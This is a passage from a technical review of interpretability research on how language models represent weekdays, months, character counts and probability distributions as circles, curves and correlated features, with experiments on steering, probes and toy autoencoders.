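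A probe fitted to a circle may find one that the model barely uses. To check this, Engels and colleagues repeated the edit in layer 8 of Mistral with a probe based on the plane from their SAE search. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe (more negative means a stronger effect). They then applied both layer 8 probes to layer 6 without refitting them. The SAE probe gave −2.32, but the ordinary probe gave 0.03, which is essentially no effect. Apparently, the unsupervised search had found a plane that the model uses across several layers, while the ordinary probe had partly fitted peculiarities of one layer.

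They also moved the activation to points across the disc, at 100 angles and up to twice the circle's radius from the center. The model's answer depended on the angle. This is the best evidence that later layers use the plane's two dimensions together, since no single coordinate can identify the angle.

The edits by Engels and colleagues support the claim that later layers take the starting day from the circle. This is narrower than their conclusion that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, because the edits would work equally well if the model read "Friday" off the circle, converted it to a number and did the addition in some other format.

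### Where the model adds

Small transformers trained only on modular addition represent numbers on circles and add them by combining angles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does the same with weekdays and months, and found that it uses a different method. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway around a circle of months.

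Feucht and colleagues first located the addition with distributed alignment search, a technique that looks for a small subspace holding one variable, such as the starting month. If the search succeeds, copying that subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. They ran the search separately for months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain addition.

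In all four tasks, the model combined the inputs at the final token, in the MLP of layer 18 (the part of the layer that contains the neurons). For weekdays, swapping the subspace for the starting day just before this MLP gave the predicted answer 98.7% of the time, and swapping the subspace for the duration gave it 98.5% of the time. Just after the MLP, swapping the inputs no longer worked cleanly, but swapping the answer succeeded 98.3% of the time.

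Circular probes detected a circular representation of the weekday at the weekday token in many layers. At the final token, they detected no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already computed the sum.

In the most telling experiments, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between tasks. When they ran the model on "6+8=" and copied the relevant subspace at layer 18 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. For months, this worked about as often as the unedited model answers such questions correctly. It was less reliable for hours and weekdays, but still worked at least 40% of the time.

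They also copied in the other direction, from month prompts into addition prompts. When they moved the subspace from "six months after August", the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Overall, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. It also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. Even when the model had answered a month question incorrectly, 63% of these edits produced the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October", for example), so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

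The numbers themselves lie on circles. A Fourier feature with period T represents a number n by the angle 360n/T degrees, so numbers T apart share a point. Llama 3.1 8B uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The table compares three sums on some of these circles and on a calendar circle of period 12.

| Sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 12 |
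|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° | 60° |
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 120° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 60° |

The numbers 2 and 14 share a point on the calendar circle, February, but they have different positions on the decimal circles, where 14 shares its position with 4 for periods below 20. A model that rotated around the calendar circle would not represent whether it had reached 2 or 14, but Llama 3.1 8B does.

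Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain addition, then used them to steer the model on calendar tasks. For "four months after March", they changed the angles from those for 7 to those for 6, aiming for June instead of July. On average, the probability moved to the intended month. But they had to scale the features to ten times their normal size, and the results for individual prompts were noisy, so these features alone do not fully control the answer.

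They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86%. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Of the 28 neurons, 16 pass Feucht and colleagues' threshold for months and 15 pass it for weekdays.

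The model's mistakes also suggest that it does not simply rotate around a circle. If it did, four months after November would be no harder to work out than four months after January. With durations of up to two full cycles, Llama 3.1 8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger. For weekdays, the figures were 95% and 65%. Larger sums also tend to involve longer durations, so this comparison alone is not conclusive.

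The weekday results are messier than those for months. When Feucht and colleagues moved weekday sums into addition prompts, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Fourier steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, perhaps because the week has no agreed first day. They are more confident that the same neurons take part in the calculation.

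These findings are compatible with the circular edits. The edits act on the weekday token in the layers before the model copies the day to the final token, where the addition then happens. Both results hold if the circle supplies the starting day and a separate mechanism does the addition. But this sequence combines results from different models. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral 7B may add differently. They also did not explain how the model turns 14 back into February, or test questions that count backwards or ask for the interval between two months.

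The model still computes with circles, though not with the one that matches the calendar, so the result does not bring back one-dimensional features. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, describes the mechanism as an addition module that manipulates circular representations of numbers.

### Steering along a smooth curve

A small test by Engels and colleagues provided the first evidence that the arcs between weekdays on the circle are meaningful. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representations of the early phrases shifted towards the previous day and those of the late phrases towards the next, as expected if the circle represented time continuously. Their definition of an irreducible feature does not require continuity, but continuity would make the circle look less like seven separate points.

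Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made a much larger case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B calendar questions and recorded its activations in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve, a spline, through the seven averages. They then drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each correct answer. These probabilities also formed a loop, because the model put most of the probability on the right day and much of the rest on the days next to it.

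Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53. Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the probability passed through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of a straight path, the unrelated tokens sometimes had more total probability than any single answer.

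They measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve in total over each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. For weekdays, the resulting paths followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal point out in a summary for Goodfire that the two geometries need not have matched, since a path through activation space could have produced messy and unrelated changes in the output.

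This is good evidence that the curve is a better guide for steering than a straight line. It is weaker evidence about the arcs between weekdays, because the model's activations and outputs determine only the seven averages on each curve, and a spline fills in the rest. An output halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday can lie exactly on the output curve even if it resembles nothing the model produces without steering.

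### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs directly by moving the activation at the weekday token in layer 2 along the same kind of spline, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As the activation moved steadily around the curve, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and a large change between one day and the next.

They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change to the layer 2 activation changes the layer 28 activation. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where sensitivity is low. On the weekday circle, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel.

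The size of this effect depends on the direction of the change. For changes along the circle, Llama 3.1 8B was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves, Mistral 7B 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. For changes in all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The logits of the day names, which are single tokens, account for part of the pattern, but the seven peaks remained when Gupta and colleagues removed those tokens from the output. They caution that nobody yet knows why low-sensitivity regions form or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies naturally occurring activations.

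The steps seem to conflict with the smooth steering, but the two experiments edit different things.

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the edited activation represents | The answer to a question | The day named in the text |
| Token and layer | Final token, layer 28 | Weekday token, layer 2 |
| Effect of steady movement on the output | Smooth | In steps |

Gupta and colleagues argue that so little computation remains at layer 28 that blending two answers almost directly blends their probabilities. After an edit in layer 2, many layers can still amplify some differences and suppress others. Consistent with this, the steps became sharper from layer to layer. Both patterns appeared on Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions, with steps at the weekday token in layer 2 and a smooth response at the final token in layer 28, so the choice of prompts does not explain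 the difference. The effect of the layer is harder to separate from that of the token, because the answer does not exist at the final token in layer 2 and editing the weekday token has no effect by layer 22. But one would expect a smooth response so close to the output whether or not the model has a use for the arcs.

If the arcs between days mean something, some text should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues tested whether time of day does this, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the hour did shift the activation towards the previous or next day, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. If position on the circle tracked time continuously through the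 week, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those caused by the hour.

They then used sentences that lead up to an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. If the circle worked as a weekly clock, the prediction should have changed by 12 hours. An edit of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction off the circle, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The model represents the time of day near the weekday, but not along the weekday circle.

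A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues varied sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" from complete confidence in one day to complete confidence in the other. As confidence fell, the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. At an even split, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre on average, and no further from the nearest spoke than before. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke. Neighbouring days were too close together for a clear test, so the evidence comes mainly from pairs two or three days apart.

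This pattern fits Chris Olah's account of a linear feature, in which scaling a vector changes its intensity but not its meaning. It fits less well with the idea that the model adds a weaker Monday to a weaker Wednesday, because the sum would lie between the two spokes.

Ordinary text might fill the arcs between weekdays with cases nobody has thought to test. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, used about a third to find the weekday plane, and analysed the rest. The arcs at first looked well populated, because activations for the same day were scattered with a typical radius of 0.65 circle radii and neighbouring days were only 0.90 circle radii apart. But when the researchers swapped in each of the other six days after the same text, all seven points usually shifted together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 and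 left seven distinct clusters. The preceding text therefore moves the whole circle without turning it, which in the toy model's terms looks like interference from other features of the text.

The results also weaken the case that the weekday circle is one irreducible feature. Seven exact points would not meet Engels and colleagues' strict definition. The circle technically meets it only because the points are scattered, and that scatter now seems to have little to do with values between the days. The circle could instead be seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, whose directions lie near a single plane. The circular edits cannot rule this out, since each day could control its own sector of the disc. This description keeps one direction per feature but gives up near-orthogonality. It also does not explain the calendar order, which probably comes from which words occur together in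 the training text.

Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to weekdays and do not regard the circle as an illusion. They acknowledge that the high sensitivity between days could partly be due to where the spline happens to run, although this would also be a reason to distrust fitted curves. A week has only seven days, so weekdays are among the concepts most likely to form separate clusters. A concept with a continuous range of values, such as colour, may behave differently.

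## Feature manifolds and continuous quantities

A network might use a feature manifold to represent a quantity with hundreds of values, such as the number of characters in a line of text, or a continuous range, such as the hue of a colour. A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space whose points stand for the values of one quantity. Giving each value its own region of activation space is less practical for these quantities than for the seven weekdays.

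A feature manifold is more specific than a multidimensional subspace. If we know only that a feature occupies a plane, we don't know which points in the plane the model uses or which values are close together. If the feature lies on a circle in that plane, the model uses only the points on the circle, the values follow an order around it, and the distance along it can measure how far apart two values are.

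*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two of them. The set could be a circle for hue or an interval of the number line for years. A feature that is only present or absent has a set with one member. As in Engels and colleagues' multidimensional hypothesis, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each active feature. The paper separates each of these vectors into a strength and a direction, which is a vector of length 1 that moves along the manifold as the feature's value changes.

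### Why a network might bend a line

One number is enough to locate a point on a curve, but the curve itself may bend through many dimensions of activation space. To see what a network could gain from this, consider four ways to store the values 1 to 12 using vectors no longer than 1:

- **Line:** value n is a vector of length n/12 in one fixed direction.
- **Circle:** value n lies at an angle θ of 30n degrees.
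- **Bent loop:** value n is the four-dimensional vector (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2, with the same θ.
- **One-hot code:** each value has its own orthogonal direction.

The table gives the dot product of the vector for 6 with each of the vectors for 6 to 12, and the distance between the vectors for neighbouring values.

| Code | Dimensions | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Distance between neighbours |
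|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Circle | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 | 0.52 |
| Bent loop | 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.80 |
| One-hot code | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

On the line, the vector for 6 has a larger dot product with the vector for 12 than with itself. A neuron that takes one dot product can therefore detect "at least 6", but not "exactly 6". Neighbouring values are also so close together that a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. The one-hot code solves both problems, but it uses a separate dimension for each value and makes 6 no more similar to 7 than to 12.

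The circle needs only two dimensions, but it works poorly with many values. With 150 values around it, neighbours would have a dot product of 0.999. The bent loop separates neighbours better, but the similarity falls to −0.50 as values get further apart and then rises again, so 12 is exactly as similar to 6 as 8 is. This rebound is called ringing, and in the toy model's terms it is interference between different values of the same feature.

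Modell and colleagues suggest that curvature also helps by letting the next layer compute more functions of a value in a single step. If a network stores a value z along a straight line, a linear map can read z but not z². If the network instead stores z along a curve that also has coordinates proportional to z², z³ and so on, a linear map can read any polynomial in z up to the highest of those powers.

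### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) traces a curve of this kind through a complete computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It studies how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width, which is common in source code, old emails and court rulings. The model has to compare the number of characters left in the line with the length of the next word, but its input tokens come without character counts. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

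Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. This shows that some direction tracks the count closely, which can be true whether the model stores the count along a line or a curve.

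Averaging the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points, and six principal components capture 95% of the variance among them. The points form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and twists further in the next three. The model thus stores 150 values in about six dimensions. As two counts move apart, their averages go from similar to dissimilar and back to similar, a pattern called ringing.

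Gurnee and colleagues argue that this rippled shape is optimal. They began with an idealised loop of vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest, and computed its best approximation in five dimensions, which also had ripples. Ripples appeared again in a simulation where 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their nearest neighbours and repelled all other points. These calculations show why packing an ordered set into few dimensions produces ripples, but not that the model's curve is the best one for predicting text.

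The researchers ran two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve. First, they deleted the six-dimensional subspace in one early layer, and the model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Second, in the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to control whether the model predicted a line break.

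Gurnee and colleagues also describe this subspace as densely active, which they say makes it less suited to superposition. Each particular count is rare, but fixed-width text always has some count to represent. Whether the sparsity assumption holds therefore depends on whether each count, such as "42 characters", is treated as a separate feature or "character count" is treated as a single one.

### Comparing two curves

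The model represents the line width on a second curve, at the newline tokens. It compares the width with the current count using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head applies one linear map to the current token's activation and another to each earlier token's activation, then takes the dot product of the first result with each of the others. The larger the dot product, the more the head attends to that earlier token.

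Gurnee and colleagues describe a "boundary head" whose maps align the directions for counts and widths. Before the maps, the directions for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After them, the similarity is close to 1 and peaks when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line's width. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern.

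The circle in the worked example shows why this needs more than one dimension. Rotating the count's vector by 30 degrees turns the vector for 6 into the vector for 7, so its dot product with the width's vector is largest when the width is one more than the count. The same method works on the bent loop if one plane rotates by 30 degrees and the other by 60. If the vectors lay along a straight line, a linear map could only rescale them, and the dot product would be a multiple of count times width. It would keep growing as either number grew, with no peak where the count approaches the width.

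A single boundary head would leave some distances ambiguous; one, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model combines several heads with different offsets. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve in a two-dimensional subspace that separates all the relevant distances. Deleting or editing this subspace changed the model's line-break predictions.

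The model's later layers represent the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to average activations predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues tested their account by inserting the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", and inserting it drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they inserted left the line break as the top prediction, and the few that disrupted it were mainly code symbols. This supports their account of how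 the heads count, though it would also be compatible with a different shape representing the count.

### Ten features or one curve

Before finding the curve, the researchers tried one-dimensional probes, but they made little progress because they did not know which quantities the model tracked. They then found the count with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Ten of its latents respond to different ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count increases. Usually two latents are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Together, the ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

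Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. Dictionary learning can find the latents automatically, but the latents break the computation into many small interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler to reason about because one rotation replaces a large table of interactions between latents. To find the curve, however, a researcher must already know which quantity to look for, and that is much harder for an abstract concept than for a character count.

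The two descriptions do not defend the original hypothesis equally well. A sum of ten fixed directions describes the count, but the directions overlap and neighbouring latents are active together. One latent at half strength could mean that the count is near the bottom or the top of that latent's range, depending on which neighbour is active. The latents therefore fail Elhage and colleagues' decomposition requirement, as do the coordinates of the weekday circle.

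### From cosine similarity to distance

Modell and colleagues offer a general theory of what distances on such a curve mean. They make two assumptions. First, values and directions correspond one to one, and the correspondence is continuous. This guarantees that a circle of values becomes a closed loop and an interval becomes a curve with two ends, however much they bend. The other assumption is that, for values close together, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

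cosine similarity = g(d²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1 as d² increases from zero. The theorem then states that

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the space of values

Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. When d is very small, c is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) × d apart. A path consists of many tiny steps, and the network stretches each of them by this same factor, √(−2g′(0)).

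Path length can be more informative than similarity, as the bent loop shows. The representations of 6 and 8 have a dot product of zero, and so do those of 6 and 12. But the path along the loop from 6 to 12 is three times as long as the path from 6 to 8, just as the difference between the values is three times as large.

To test the theory, Modell and colleagues linked each representation to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes through the resulting network. For the representations of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues had found in GPT-2, the order along the route from 1900 matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances did not match the calendar, because recent years were too far apart. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between route length and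 distance on this new scale was 0.99.

They also used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole passage into one vector. Dates fitted a 365-day circle well, with a correlation of 0.97. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the researchers considered the match between distances only weakly plausible. In both cases, the distances fitted only after they reduced the vectors to a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure of their own.

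The correlation for years is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers introduced the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. Any curve would fit perfectly if the distance between two years were defined as the length of the curve between them. A logarithm with a fixed end date allows far less freedom than that, but predicting the scale in advance would have been a stronger test. The order of the years is better evidence, since the neighbour links did not use the dates.

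### Probability distributions as features

A network can also represent a probability distribution. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3, a random process with three hidden states. An observer who sees only its symbols cannot be sure of the current state but can calculate each state's probability. The three probabilities sum to 1, so each such belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new symbol moves the point, and the reachable points form a fractal.

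Shai and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream in which the activations closely resembled this fractal. The match is convincing because the mathematics of the process determined the pattern in advance, and a linear projection is unlikely to produce such fine detail by accident. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that the activations form a very different fractal between attention and the MLP. Attention builds this intermediate pattern by adding weighted vectors, and the activations match the theoretical beliefs only at the final layer.

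This triangle is flat, so it challenges the toy model less than a curve does. One could describe any point in it as a sum of three fixed directions, each scaled by the probability of one state, which satisfies the linear representation hypothesis. But the independence assumption fails, because raising one probability must lower the others, and the sparsity assumption probably fails too, because an uncertain observer gives some probability to all three states.

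Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for beliefs in an ordinary language model, Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. The activations formed one smooth curve as μ varied from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, and another as σ varied from 20 to 200 with μ fixed at 500.

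Some curvature is expected here even if a network represents probabilities linearly. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100 has two humps and a standard deviation of about 224, so it is not the normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The normal distributions therefore form a curved set inside a flat space of all distributions.

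The curvature matters for steering. Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from the average for μ = 300 towards the average for μ = 700. By the time the mean of the output reached 500, its spread was much too large. The spread stayed much closer to 100 when they followed a smooth curve through the averages for intermediate means.

They also tested whether the mean and the spread behave as two additive features. Starting from the point for μ = 500 and σ = 100, they added the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread, and compared the result with the actual average for that combination. The predictions were clearly wrong. In this experiment, the mean and the spread do not have separate, additive representations, at least none that can be found from these two curves. Treating them as one two-dimensional feature would preserve additivity but leave researchers with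 less structure to decompose.

### Curves drawn through points

Anyone who knows the order of a set of points can draw a smooth curve through them, so a curve alone does not show that the model uses the space between them. The weekday circle met neither of the two criteria that Gupta and colleagues set: natural inputs should produce activations between the points, and those activations should affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values would.

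The experiments of Modell and colleagues answer only part of this objection. Their neighbour links recovered the order of the years without using the labels, so the researchers did not impose that order. But the weekday averages also have the right order, and the researchers did not edit any activations to see how a model would respond.

The evidence for the character-count curve is better. Probes trained to identify the count had a typical error of about five characters, which suggests that although counts are whole numbers, the model does not represent the 150 counts as separate clusters, and the activations for nearby counts overlap. The boundary heads also use the order of the counts. A single linear map shifts the whole range of counts along the curve by roughly the same amount, which, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, would not be possible with an arbitrary strongly curved line. However,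 their substitutions used only the averages for whole counts, so they did not test whether the model responds smoothly between one count and the next.

The mean of a normal distribution can take any value, so it allows a more direct test. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to recognise particular means, then estimated the probe for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. They report that the interpolation worked when compared with a probe trained on real sequences with a mean of 350. Probes also became less accurate when applied further along the curve, as expected if the relevant direction gradually turns. The steering results are weaker evidence of continuity because Sarfati and colleagues edited the last layer, and Gupta and colleagues had found that edits close to the output can produce smooth changes even for weekdays.

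A further experiment shows that conclusions depend on which curve the researcher draws. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700 without changing the standard deviation. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The activations therefore left the curve for σ = 100 and crossed a region of greater uncertainty as they moved from 300 to 700.

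## Correlated features and interference that helps

Several language models place the months on a circle in calendar order, possibly because the features for neighbouring months are correlated in ordinary text. January, for example, shares passages with February more often than with July. A network could use this correlation by placing neighbouring months close together, even if it never calculated with dates. Most of the toy model's theory excludes this possibility because it assumes that features are independent, so interference between them is only noise. When features are correlated, the presence of one is evidence for another, and interference can carry that evidence.

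### Correlations in the 2022 experiments

Elhage and colleagues examined two kinds of dependence between features in small experiments. In a correlated set, all the features are active on the same inputs, but each takes its own random strength. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be active at a time. They trained the ReLU model with two hidden dimensions so that they could plot every feature direction.

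| Features | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|
| Two correlated pairs | The members of each pair lie at right angles |
| Two anticorrelated pairs | The members of each pair point in opposite directions |
| Three correlated pairs | All six form a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side |

The loss explains all three arrangements. Right angles remove interference between features that are active together. Opposite directions add no loss when two features never occur together. Six directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so some correlated features must overlap. If they lie side by side, each adds to the other's readout when that readout should be positive, whereas opposite directions would make them cancel. The original experiments on correlated features therefore already contained interference that helps.

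A larger model represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Each set formed its own nearly orthogonal basis, so most of the overlap was between features in different sets. Elhage and colleagues suggested that if real networks do the same, methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) might work well on a narrow range of inputs, even when the network as a whole is in superposition.

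When a network has too little capacity, it merges correlated features. For a pair a and b, it keeps the principal component (a + b)/√2 and loses the difference (a − b)/√2. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, none merged when the features were active on less than about 5% of inputs. One pair merged between 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three between 25% and 50%. When features were active even more often, the solution was the same as PCA. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition.

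Merging loses information in these experiments because the two features' strengths are independent. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the merged feature gives 0.6 for both. For very sparse pairs, the lost difference accounts for about an eighth of the pair's variance.

### When interference carries the signal

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that interference can do much more than these experiments suggest. They split the toy model's readout of feature i into two parts:

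x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The term ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ is the signal from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from the other features. If the features are independent, the interference carries no information about xᵢ, so the network can only keep it small or filter it out. If they are correlated, the interference may rise and fall with xᵢ. Prieto and colleagues call the interference constructive when it improves the reconstruction.

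The smallest example has one hidden dimension and two features that always have the same value x. If both weights are 1/√2, the hidden value is x/√2 + x/√2 = √2·x, and multiplying it by 1/√2 gives a readout of x for each feature. Half of each readout is signal and half is interference, yet the reconstruction is exact without a ReLU or a bias. The antipodal weights 1 and −1, which suit sparse independent features, would lose both features here because the hidden value would always be x − x = 0.

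However, aligned weights do not prove that features are correlated. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath in which two independent features share one dimension in a model without a bias. When both features are important and not very sparse, both weights can again end up near 1/√2.

### Low rank and small weights

The two-feature example is a case of a more general result. The covariance matrix of a set of features records how each pair varies together, and its rank is the number of independent ways in which the whole set can vary. Two features that are always equal have a covariance matrix of rank 1. If the rank is no more than the number of hidden dimensions, m, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct all n features perfectly by projecting them onto their principal components. The interference on feature i is then

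(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

This follows because the readout equals xᵢ and the signal contributes ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ, so the other features must contribute the remaining (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ. When xᵢ is zero, their contributions sum to zero.

Suppose the strength of each month is the cosine of its angle from some point on a calendar circle. This is unrealistic, since half the strengths are negative, but it makes the arithmetic easy. Two numbers determine all twelve strengths, so two hidden dimensions are enough. Each month's direction has a squared length of 1/6, so the signal supplies a sixth of the month's readout and interference supplies five-sixths.

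The same example shows why weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours such solutions. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of about length 1 for every feature it represents, so if it represents all n features, its squared weights add up to about n. The squared weights of a projection onto m dimensions add up to exactly m. For the twelve months, the totals are 12 and 2. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, they would be about 10,000 and 1,000.

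Smaller weights are an advantage only if the projection is accurate, and a projection loses any variance outside its m dimensions. Prieto and colleagues note that in the 2022 experiments every principal component carried substantial variance, so a projection had to merge the members of each pair. Projection works better on text because a modest number of components captures much of the variance. A network can then combine the two methods, using correlations for most of the reconstruction and a ReLU with a negative bias to remove the remaining error. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when each method dominates.

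They tested the trade-off on twelve artificial binary features with cyclic correlations. A linear autoencoder always learned the projection. The ReLU autoencoder did the same with up to five hidden dimensions, arranging the features in a circle when it had only two. With six to ten dimensions, it switched to antipodal pairs, which need at least six dimensions to hold twelve features. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension, and the weights showed no sign of the circle.

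### Compressing the words of Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues built a setting called Bag-of-Words Superposition to study realistic correlations among known features. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each chunk of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs became a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every word that appeared in the chunk. They trained the toy model to compress and reconstruct about 1.6 million of these lists.

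Before any training, PCA on the twelve month entries in this data already arranges the months in a circle in calendar order. The month directions in a trained autoencoder with 1,000 hidden dimensions form a similar circle, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with. "December" therefore adds to the readout of "Christmas". If a chunk mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel.

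Prieto and colleagues define a feature as being in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with another's and a linear decoder can still recover it to a chosen accuracy. In nonlinear superposition, only a nonlinear decoder can. They trained a linear decoder to recover the months and reached an R² of 0.98, although none of the month directions were orthogonal. This result does not show how much the interference helps, because a separately trained decoder can correct for overlapping directions, and twelve frequent words might each have most of a dimension to themselves.

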